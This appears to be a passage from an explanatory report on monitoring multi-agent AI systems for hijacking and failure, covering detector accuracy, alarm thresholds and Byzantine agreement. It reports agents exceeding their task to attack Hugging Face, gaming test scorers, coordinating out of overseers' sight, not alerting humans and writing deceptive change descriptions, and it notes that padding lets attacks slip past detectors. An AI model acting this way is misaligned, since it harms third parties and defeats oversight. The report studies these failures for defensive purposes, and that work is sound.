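Like AcMAS, the detector scores activations by their distance from normal ones, which here come from successful runs alone:

1. Just before each step, the software records the agent's final-layer activation, h, which is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of each number across the steps of successful runs.
3. It scores each step of a new run by its distance from that mean: z = ‖(h − μ) ÷ σ‖ ÷ √4,096.
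4. The highest z in the run becomes the run's score.

For example, if every number in a step is two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2. The table compares this detector with others on the same runs. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.65–0.78 |
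| Repeated actions and phrases | 0.670 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.56–0.72 |
| Unfamiliar sequences of tools (modelled on SentinelAgent) | 0.619 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Meaning of the agent's text | 0.551 | 0.48–0.62 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 | 0.36–0.50 |

Counting steps worked fairly close to as well as reading activations. Part of the activation detector's success came from differences in length, because its AUROC fell to 0.679 when Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length. But length is an unreliable clue, since failed airline runs had longer transcripts than successful ones, while failed shop runs had slightly shorter ones.

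The language-model judge called 99 per cent of runs failures. Its AUROC, calculated from the probability it gave to each verdict, was no better than chance. Some customers' requests required no change to the database, so a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database might have done better, and Naagarajan and Streif tried only one model with one prompt.

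The text detector's score depended heavily on which model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 in an older set of runs with GPT-4o in that role, but 0.547 with an open model, although the agent's settings were the same. A supplier that tests a text monitor on simulated customers could therefore get a misleading result.

These figures include failures in which a tool returned an error during the run. On 73 failures without such an error, compared with 62 successes, activations scored 0.624 (interval 0.52 to 0.72), which is only slightly better than chance.

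SILENT-Bench measures task failure, not malice. Nobody hijacked the agents, and most failures were omissions. When the researchers replayed 596 failed runs, they found only 66 in which the agent had made the goal unreachable at some identifiable step. A hijacked sales agent that filled every order correctly while leaking the price list could count as a success. The supplier therefore can't use the results to estimate how many hijackings a monitor would catch, but can use their realistic error rates to work out how often alarms are right.

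### From error rates to false alarms

Naagarajan and Streif give those error rates for a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors, tested on the older set of 165 runs. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of successful runs, it caught 63.2 per cent of failures. Precision was 0.98, but only because 87 per cent of the runs had failed. For any other failure rate, π, precision is:

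precision = (recall × π) ÷ (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

If 1 per cent of 10,000 runs fail, there are 100 failures and 9,900 successes. The monitor catches about 63 of the failures and wrongly flags 990 of the successes, so only 6 per cent of its alarms are right. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates. Its last column uses a stricter threshold, which flags 5 per cent of successful runs and catches 57.6 per cent of failures.

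| Runs that fail | Right alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Precision | Precision, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,528 | 600 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 316 | 950 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 63 | 990 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 999 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by recall divided by the false-positive rate, a ratio of 6.3 here. At a 1 per cent failure rate, odds of 1 to 99 become 6.3 to 99. For half the alarms to be right at that rate, the multiplier would have to be 99. With the same recall, the monitor could then flag no more than about 0.6 per cent of successful runs. The older set contained only 21 successes, too few to show whether any threshold achieves that.

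Even when a probe flags few calls, it can flag most episodes (complete runs). *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags tool calls in which an agent leaks information, and 24 per cent of the flagged calls were real leaks. With 5 per cent of calls flagged, 59 per cent of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been about 69 per cent if the flags were independent, but they cluster in the same episodes. A supplier that stopped its agent at the first flag would therefore interrupt most of its work.

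### Why high test scores don't carry over

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on teams in which up to 40 per cent of the agents were compromised. If 40 per cent of agents are abnormal, 93 per cent of the alarms from a monitor with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would be right, but that share would fall to 16 per cent if only 1 per cent of agents were abnormal.

Test sets like this are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16 to 86 per cent of cases were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. *StepShield* (2026) does calculate precision, the share of alarms that are right, and finds that it is 60 per cent for a language-model judge when 8.1 per cent of agents are rogue. If 1 per cent of agents were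 rogue, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15 per cent.

Precision also depends on what the normal cases are like. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors uses the tools an agent calls and simple features such as run length. Its AUROC was 0.879, but if 2 per cent of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. It flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and 39 per cent of harmless runs that resembled attacks. A supplier with many unusual but honest orders would therefore get more false alarms than one with routine business.

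A detector can also raise many more false alarms when the agent gets new tools. Another of their detectors, which reads the sequence of tool calls, flagged 4.5 per cent of harmless runs when it had the names of all the tools, and 74 per cent when the researchers hid the names.

Detectors trained on one collection of attacks, AgentDrift, did no better than chance on another, AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Five fixed phrases appear in nearly all of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs, so a detector can score well by learning those phrases. Attackers can exploit such shortcuts. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each malicious text, the tool-and-length detector's recall fell from 77 to 3 per cent. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool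 an agent.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But with an open model, its own rule for raising alarms flagged 17 per cent of harmless runs. At a 2 per cent attack rate, about one alarm in ten would be right. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about one in three would be right on AgentDojo, but only one in 19 on AgentDrift. These results don't show that the published detectors in the audit would fail in the same way, because the team tested mostly simple detectors of its own.

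Simulated drift can make detection look easier still. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated 17 agents at a financial institution. Their monitor measures how far the average embedding of an agent's written reasoning over its latest 100 runs has moved from the average over approved runs. It caught all seven drifting agents and flagged none of the ten healthy ones. However, the simulation used random lists of numbers in place of reasoning from a language model, and the researchers shifted the drifting agents' numbers so far that these agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold.

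The absence of false alarms proves little either. The design allows a false flag in 1 to 10 per cent of checks, depending on how important the agent is, so ten healthy agents would all pass a single check about 55 per cent of the time.

The simulation is more informative about how to set a threshold. A common method estimates normal variation by comparing two halves of the approved runs. For the most important agents, this means comparing 250 runs with 250. The monitor averages only 100 recent runs, and that average varies more, so the threshold was too low. The monitor flagged healthy agents in this group about 90 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 runs, the sizes the monitor compares, solved the problem.

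### What a fair test would report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers report precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1 to 10 per cent, and describe the harmless cases used to calculate each figure. They also recommend setting thresholds without looking at the test data, including tools the monitor has never seen, and comparing the monitor with a very simple method. This comparison matters because a step counter beat most of the other methods in SILENT-Bench.

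The stated rate also needs to be justified. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions, reports precision assuming a rate of 8 per cent. That figure is based on how often users make malicious requests, which the researchers acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Nobody has a reliable rate for hijacked sales agents, so a table showing precision at several rates would be more useful to the supplier than a single figure. The table should also give the number of false alarms per day or per conversation, because people have to deal with each one.

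### When to cut an agent off

A mostly false alarm can still justify stopping an agent if the possible harm is large enough. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right. Let H be the harm that stopping the agent would avoid if something is wrong, and C the cost of stopping an agent that is sound. Stopping is better than carrying on when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by p × C gives H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p. If p is 0.25, the harm must be more than 3 times the cost. If p is 0.06, it must be more than about 16 times the cost.

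Suppose cutting off a hijacked sales agent would save the retailer £20,000, including the £18,400 for Tuesday's order. Cutting off a sound agent would cost £3,000 in urgent purchases elsewhere. The saving is 6.7 times the cost, so the retailer should cut the agent off if p, the probability that it is hijacked, is 0.25, but not if it is 0.06.

The retailer needs to know the cost of both kinds of error to make a decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes questions that leave out one of these costs, and the correct answer is to give a probability and make no decision. If it can, the retailer should also use the probability that this particular alarm is right, because an alarm with an extreme score is more likely to be right than one just above the threshold.

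Even a crude monitor can be worth using when most runs fail and stopping one does little harm. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) stops a coding agent when a run seems to be going wrong. Despite a false-positive rate of 13.64 per cent, it saved 34 per cent of the tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18 to 22 per cent. A sales agent that handles 99 orders in 100 correctly is a very different case, because a monitor would have few failures to catch and many correct orders it could wrongly stop.

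Intervening in a sound agent's work can do real damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it expected a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. They show that this raises the success rate only when:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

Here p is the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes intervention spoils. This is the cut-off rule again, with r in place of the harm avoided and d in place of the cost.

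On questions that required facts from several documents, even the best version of the intervention cut one model's success rate from 64 per cent to 38.5 per cent and left another's at 70 per cent. In a simulated household, where an agent failed 89 per cent of its tasks in a trial, intervention turned about 12 per cent of failures into successes and about 56 per cent of successes into failures. At those rates, the formula predicts that intervention will help if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of its tasks. It should therefore have helped here, and in the full test it raised success by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 tasks before turning on such a system. The same trial would suit AcMAS's correction step, which also changes the work of any sound agent it flags.

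### Responses between ignoring and isolating

The retailer has options between paying £18,400 and cutting the supplier off, such as halving the order. Each response has its own H and C, and the best one has the highest p × H − (1 − p) × C. The amounts below are invented, except for the £9,200 the retailer would keep by halving the order.

| Response | Harm avoided if something is wrong | Cost if nothing is wrong | Best when p is |
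|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | £0 | £0 | below 0.25% |
| Ask again | £2,000 | £5 | 0.25–1.3% |
| Limit the order to 200 cases | £9,200 | £100 | 1.3–4.2% |
| Hold the payment until a person has phoned the supplier | £16,000 | £400 | 4.2–39% |
| Isolate the sales agent | £20,000 | £3,000 | above 39% |

The point at which one response becomes better than another depends only on the differences between them. Isolating the agent avoids £4,000 more harm than holding the payment if the alarm is right, but costs £2,600 more if the agent is sound, so it is better once p × 4,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 2,600. At p = 0.25, isolating the agent is £2,750 better than doing nothing on average, but holding the payment is £3,700 better. The cut-off rule alone would have favoured isolation because it compares isolation only with doing nothing.

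A second check can also change p. Suppose the purchasing agent compares the £46 quote with other suppliers' prices, and this check catches 80 per cent of bad quotes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. If the quote fails, p rises from 0.06 to about 0.5. If it passes, p falls to about 0.01. The calculation assumes that the check and the original alarm make independent mistakes, which they won't if both rely on the same price history.

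Questions to the sales agent should be neutral. According to *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), falsely accused agents may accept the accusation and damage correct work. A message such as "please confirm the payment terms in our contract" is therefore safer than "your quote is wrong". In the same paper, requiring the agent to find new evidence before undoing anything reduced the severity of false confessions by about 57 per cent. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent produced evidence or a user confirmed them reduced excessive corrections by about 72 per cent.

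Limits and holds work best on actions that are hard to undo. The retailer can block advance payments but let the sales agent keep quoting prices. However, *SentryBench* (2026), which covers agents in public safety, shows that refusing to act can increase total harm. It assigns one penalty to missing a real emergency and another to taking an unwarranted action. A day's hold on payments may be harmless for a coffee order but could be dangerous for an urgent medicine.

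Isolation is the most disruptive response, partly because other agents may depend on the one that stops. In the simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, one failed agent led the system to block six others that had passed their own tests. Their design therefore has two stages. If an agent's drift is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, it keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. The system isolates the agent if the drift is greater, or if nobody resolves the case within 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the agent's importance. Even two days is too long when the purchasing agent could make a payment in seconds, so an exchange between companies also needs an immediate hold on the payment.

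### Can people keep up with the alarms?

At a 1 per cent failure rate, the monitor in the earlier calculation raises 1,053 alarms in 10,000 runs. If the supplier handles that many runs a day and each alarm takes five minutes to check, it needs 11 people working eight-hour days. On average, each person would find a real failure about every 84 minutes. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that routine interruptions train people to approve even the most important alerts without careful checking.

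The problem is serious, but human review is still possible. Software can hold a payment immediately, and a person can take an hour to decide whether to release it. People only have to match the agents' speed if every alarm stops all activity. Chen and colleagues propose a model that assesses each action separately and chooses whether to carry it out, refer it to a person or refuse it. They aim to avoid interrupting actions that belong to a risky category but are harmless in context.

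The supplier can also set the threshold according to how many alarms its staff can handle. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this, and would use the monitor to rank runs for review instead of relying on its classifications. If staff had time for 100 checks a day, they could start with the highest scores and group alarms from the same conversation. Some real failures would then go unreviewed, so the supplier would still need automatic limits on what any one agent can spend.

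A shortage of reviewers also changes which response is best. If delays raised the cost of holding a sound payment from £400 to £1,500, the retailer should hold payments only when p is above 17 per cent, and limit the order below that. Deadlines must also allow for the shortage, because under Narayanan and Nagaraj's design the system would isolate innocent agents if an overworked team missed its deadlines. An attacker could make this worse by setting off harmless alarms until the queue was full.

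For the £46 quote, the retailer could set its purchasing agent to refuse advance payment, buy two days' coffee from another supplier, and leave a note for an employee. The employee could phone the supplier that afternoon, using a number from the original contract rather than one the sales agent had just provided.

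## What happens when several agents go wrong together?

Like the graph detectors, a vote among agents works only if most of them are sound. Suppose the retailer asks seven of its own agents to vote on the £46 quote. If one has read a hidden instruction, the other six outvote it, but if five have read it, they outvote the two sound agents.

### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

If a trusted program counts the seven votes, four sound agents are enough, so the group can tolerate three faulty ones. It can tolerate fewer if the agents can rely only on each other's messages, because a faulty agent can give different partners different answers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty in this way. Seven agents can therefore tolerate only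 two faulty ones.

Agreement here means that all the sound agents act on the same instruction, and that if the sender is sound, they follow what it sent. To see why three agents aren't enough, suppose the purchasing agent tells the stock and finance agents whether to accept a quote, and each then tells the other what it heard. The stock agent hears "accept", but the finance agent reports hearing "refuse". If the finance agent is lying, the stock agent should accept. If the purchasing agent sent two different instructions, the stock agent receives the same messages, so it has to accept in that case too. But the finance agent really did hear "refuse" this time, and by the same reasoning it refuses, so two sound agents do opposite things.

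Adding a research agent solves this. The three agents that receive the instruction tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the finance agent lies, the stock agent still has two reports of "accept". If the purchasing agent sends "accept" to two agents and "refuse" to the third, all three end up with the same reports and accept.

Signatures help even more. If the purchasing agent has to sign its instructions, the other agents can compare the signed copies and, if they conflict, fall back on a rule such as refusing. Sound agents can then agree no matter how many others are faulty, as long as nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive on time. But they may agree on something harmful: five agents that have all read the same hidden instruction can sign every message truthfully and still vote to pay in advance.

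### When failures have a shared cause

The 3f + 1 rule doesn't give the probability that more than f agents will fail. Suppose each of seven agents has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more agents fail together is 0.4 per cent. If every failure comes from a single cause that affects all seven at once, such as a bad update to the model they all use, the chance is 5 per cent.

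The table adds an intermediate case, in which one in five of each agent's failures has a cause that affects every agent. It also shows whether a larger group would help.

| Group | Failures it can tolerate | Too many fail, all independent | Too many fail, one in five shared | Too many fail, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agents | 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 13 agents | 4 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5% |

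Adding six agents makes the group far safer if failures are independent, but makes little difference if even a fifth of the failures share a cause. The retailer would gain more by removing that cause, for example by running some of the agents on a different model.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. For forecasters with equally large errors, a standard formula converts a correlation, r, into the number of independent forecasters that would be as useful as n correlated ones:

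effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.77, averaging the three models is only as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, averaging three people would be as good as averaging 2.1 independent ones.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference, because the range for people comes from research published in 2014 that used different questions. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from hard questions rather than shared flaws in the models.

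*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that made mistakes at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. The study found more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. A retailer that picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects. Neither study tested whether a hidden instruction that works on one model also works on another, which matters more for hijacking.

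### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

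The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of these tasks are impossible, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but on 8 July some began leaving messages where others could read them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

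About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on, the agents found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scoring program. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist, and days of discussion among hundreds of agents didn't correct the mistake.

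Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, though some perhaps only briefly. A monitor that compared agents with their peers that afternoon would therefore have flagged the agents that stayed out.

It is hard to tell how much of this was peer influence, since copies of one model with similar tasks might have made the same choice separately. Some agents did mention others in their recorded reasoning. One recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Better evidence comes from agents that gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. One of them still had a large budget and would have had no reason to do this alone. It doubted that the sacrifice was worthwhile but agreed after others pressed it.

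The agents faced a version of the Byzantine problem, because anyone could post on the board under another agent's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures helped agents confirm who had sent an instruction, but some of the instructions were to do more hacking.

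### Who objected, and who told a person

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task but rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and stopped when another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

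In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person or reporting the behaviour outside the group. None did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others treated the board as the authority to report to.

These counts are uncertain because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period the researchers studied and could remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use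 of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The transcripts also cover only agents that came into contact with the board, so we can't tell how many of the tens of thousands of others would have joined if they had found it.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes some 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German wiki in June, mostly to help one another with a web-search task. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers have since found ten more sites that agents used, and that nobody has yet traced most of them to a company.

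### An experiment on peer influence

A controlled experiment can separate peer influence from shared inclination by changing only what the other agents do. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa of the security company Check Point, describes one that the company ran. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read messages that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates.

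The table shows how often the agent opened the folder. Each series of tests had its own baseline.

| What the teammates did | Violations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that opening the folder would cost less than the delay | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed with the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
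| Four agreed with the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
| Eight agreed with the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

Direct arguments made the agent more likely to follow the rule, but it became much less likely to follow it when its teammates quietly changed their behaviour. A filter for messages urging agents to break rules would miss these changes because the teammates gave no reasons and made no requests.

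In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never gave a teammate as its reason. It gave no explanation at all in about 90 per cent of those cases, so the omission is not strong evidence of concealment. In the rest, it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction had been lifted. The reversals may have made that message more believable, in which case the agent was drawing a conclusion about the rule instead of simply copying the group. Either way, an investigator who read only the agent's explanations would miss the teammates' role.

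The experiment tested one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name, in one scenario. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and an agent that starts undecided is easier to sway. Check Point sells software that blocks this kind of action, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

PsyPost reports that De Marzo and colleagues found that most models were less influenced by the majority as the group grew, but the strongest models could still reach a consensus in groups of over a thousand. That is about the size of the group on OpenAI's improvised board, although reaching a consensus in an experiment is much simpler than attacking a company.

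The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In Check Point's test, the agent broke the rule in fewer than half the runs when no teammate changed course. An operator would learn little from those runs about how the agent behaves after eight teammates have changed course.

Laurmaa recommends a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time. If each of ten agents has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule in any hour, and they act independently, three or more will break it in the same hour only about once in 1,160 hours, or 48 days. An alarm set at three would therefore rarely sound by chance. It would still work after most of the group had gone wrong, because it compares the group's current behaviour with the group's past behaviour. It would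 also sound if the operator had relaxed the rule and forgotten to update the monitor, but a person could check that quickly.

### Can agents report one another?

Many agents objected to cheating in a Google DeepMind study, but it still spread. For *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents 71 maths problems and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. The system put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. Within 27 minutes, the program had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

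| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the instruction |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Carried on without noticing |

Of the agents that noticed the cheating, 24 resisted and 14 joined in. One agent tested the flaw without exploiting it, warned the others publicly and filed a report that named the method. But nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents could not remove the fake proofs.

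All 100 agents ran on the same model, according to the technology site tbreak, yet they split into four groups, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee that agents will go wrong together. The same four groups also appeared in other runs. The converts behaved rather like the agent in Check Point's test. After seeing others cheat without consequences, one convert decided that the threat of disqualification was a bluff.

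A quarter of these agents objected, while almost none of those on OpenAI's improvised board did. Paglieri and colleagues point out that their agents communicated openly, while the agents in the other incidents used hidden channels. I give more weight to two other differences. Each maths problem went to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so the cheats were taking problems away from the honest agents, whereas a trick that beat ExploitGym would have helped everyone on the board. The maths agents also had an address for complaints, while some of the ExploitGym agents reasoned that they had nobody to tell. The studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

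If incentives were the main cause, the supplier shouldn't expect much help from its other agents. An agent instructed to raise the margin would have little reason to report a sales agent that charges £46.

### Peers or outside monitors?

The maths study also shows what peers can add to an outside monitor. The program that checked the proofs accepted every fake one, but agents that read the proofs recognised them as fraudulent. Their reports were useful even to someone who didn't trust the agents, because a person could have checked the code for the flaw they named. The 24 whistleblowers aren't 24 independent confirmations, though, since they ran on the same model and read the same library.

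Paglieri and colleagues want to give agents more power to enforce rules, such as sanctions that grow with each offence. This power would have helped the honest agents in their study, but a faulty agent could misuse it. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, computationalphilosopher describes an experiment in which one agent in a team sabotaged a shared simulation. Its teammates usually logged and reversed its changes. In the most worrying case, the saboteur was also the team's auditor and used its authority to put errors into every other agent's code. It seems safer to let agents report problems and have someone outside the group decide whether to stop an agent.

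An outside monitor isn't independent if it shares the agents' weaknesses. In the Hugging Face investigation, an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to a private code store. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues asked a second copy to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

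Simple measurements avoid this weakness. On 4 July, before the attack, an earlier set of agents used an internal software store so heavily that they caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The outage was a crude signal that exposed a problem, but OpenAI's response didn't prevent the next one.

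The supplier could combine these approaches by giving its agents an address for reports and having a person, or a monitor built on a different model, compare each report with the logs. The retailer can't see the supplier's logs, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on any agent's honesty. Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model, where messages from other agents can't change them. If the retailer's payment software blocks all advance payments, its agents can't make one even if all seven vote to pay.
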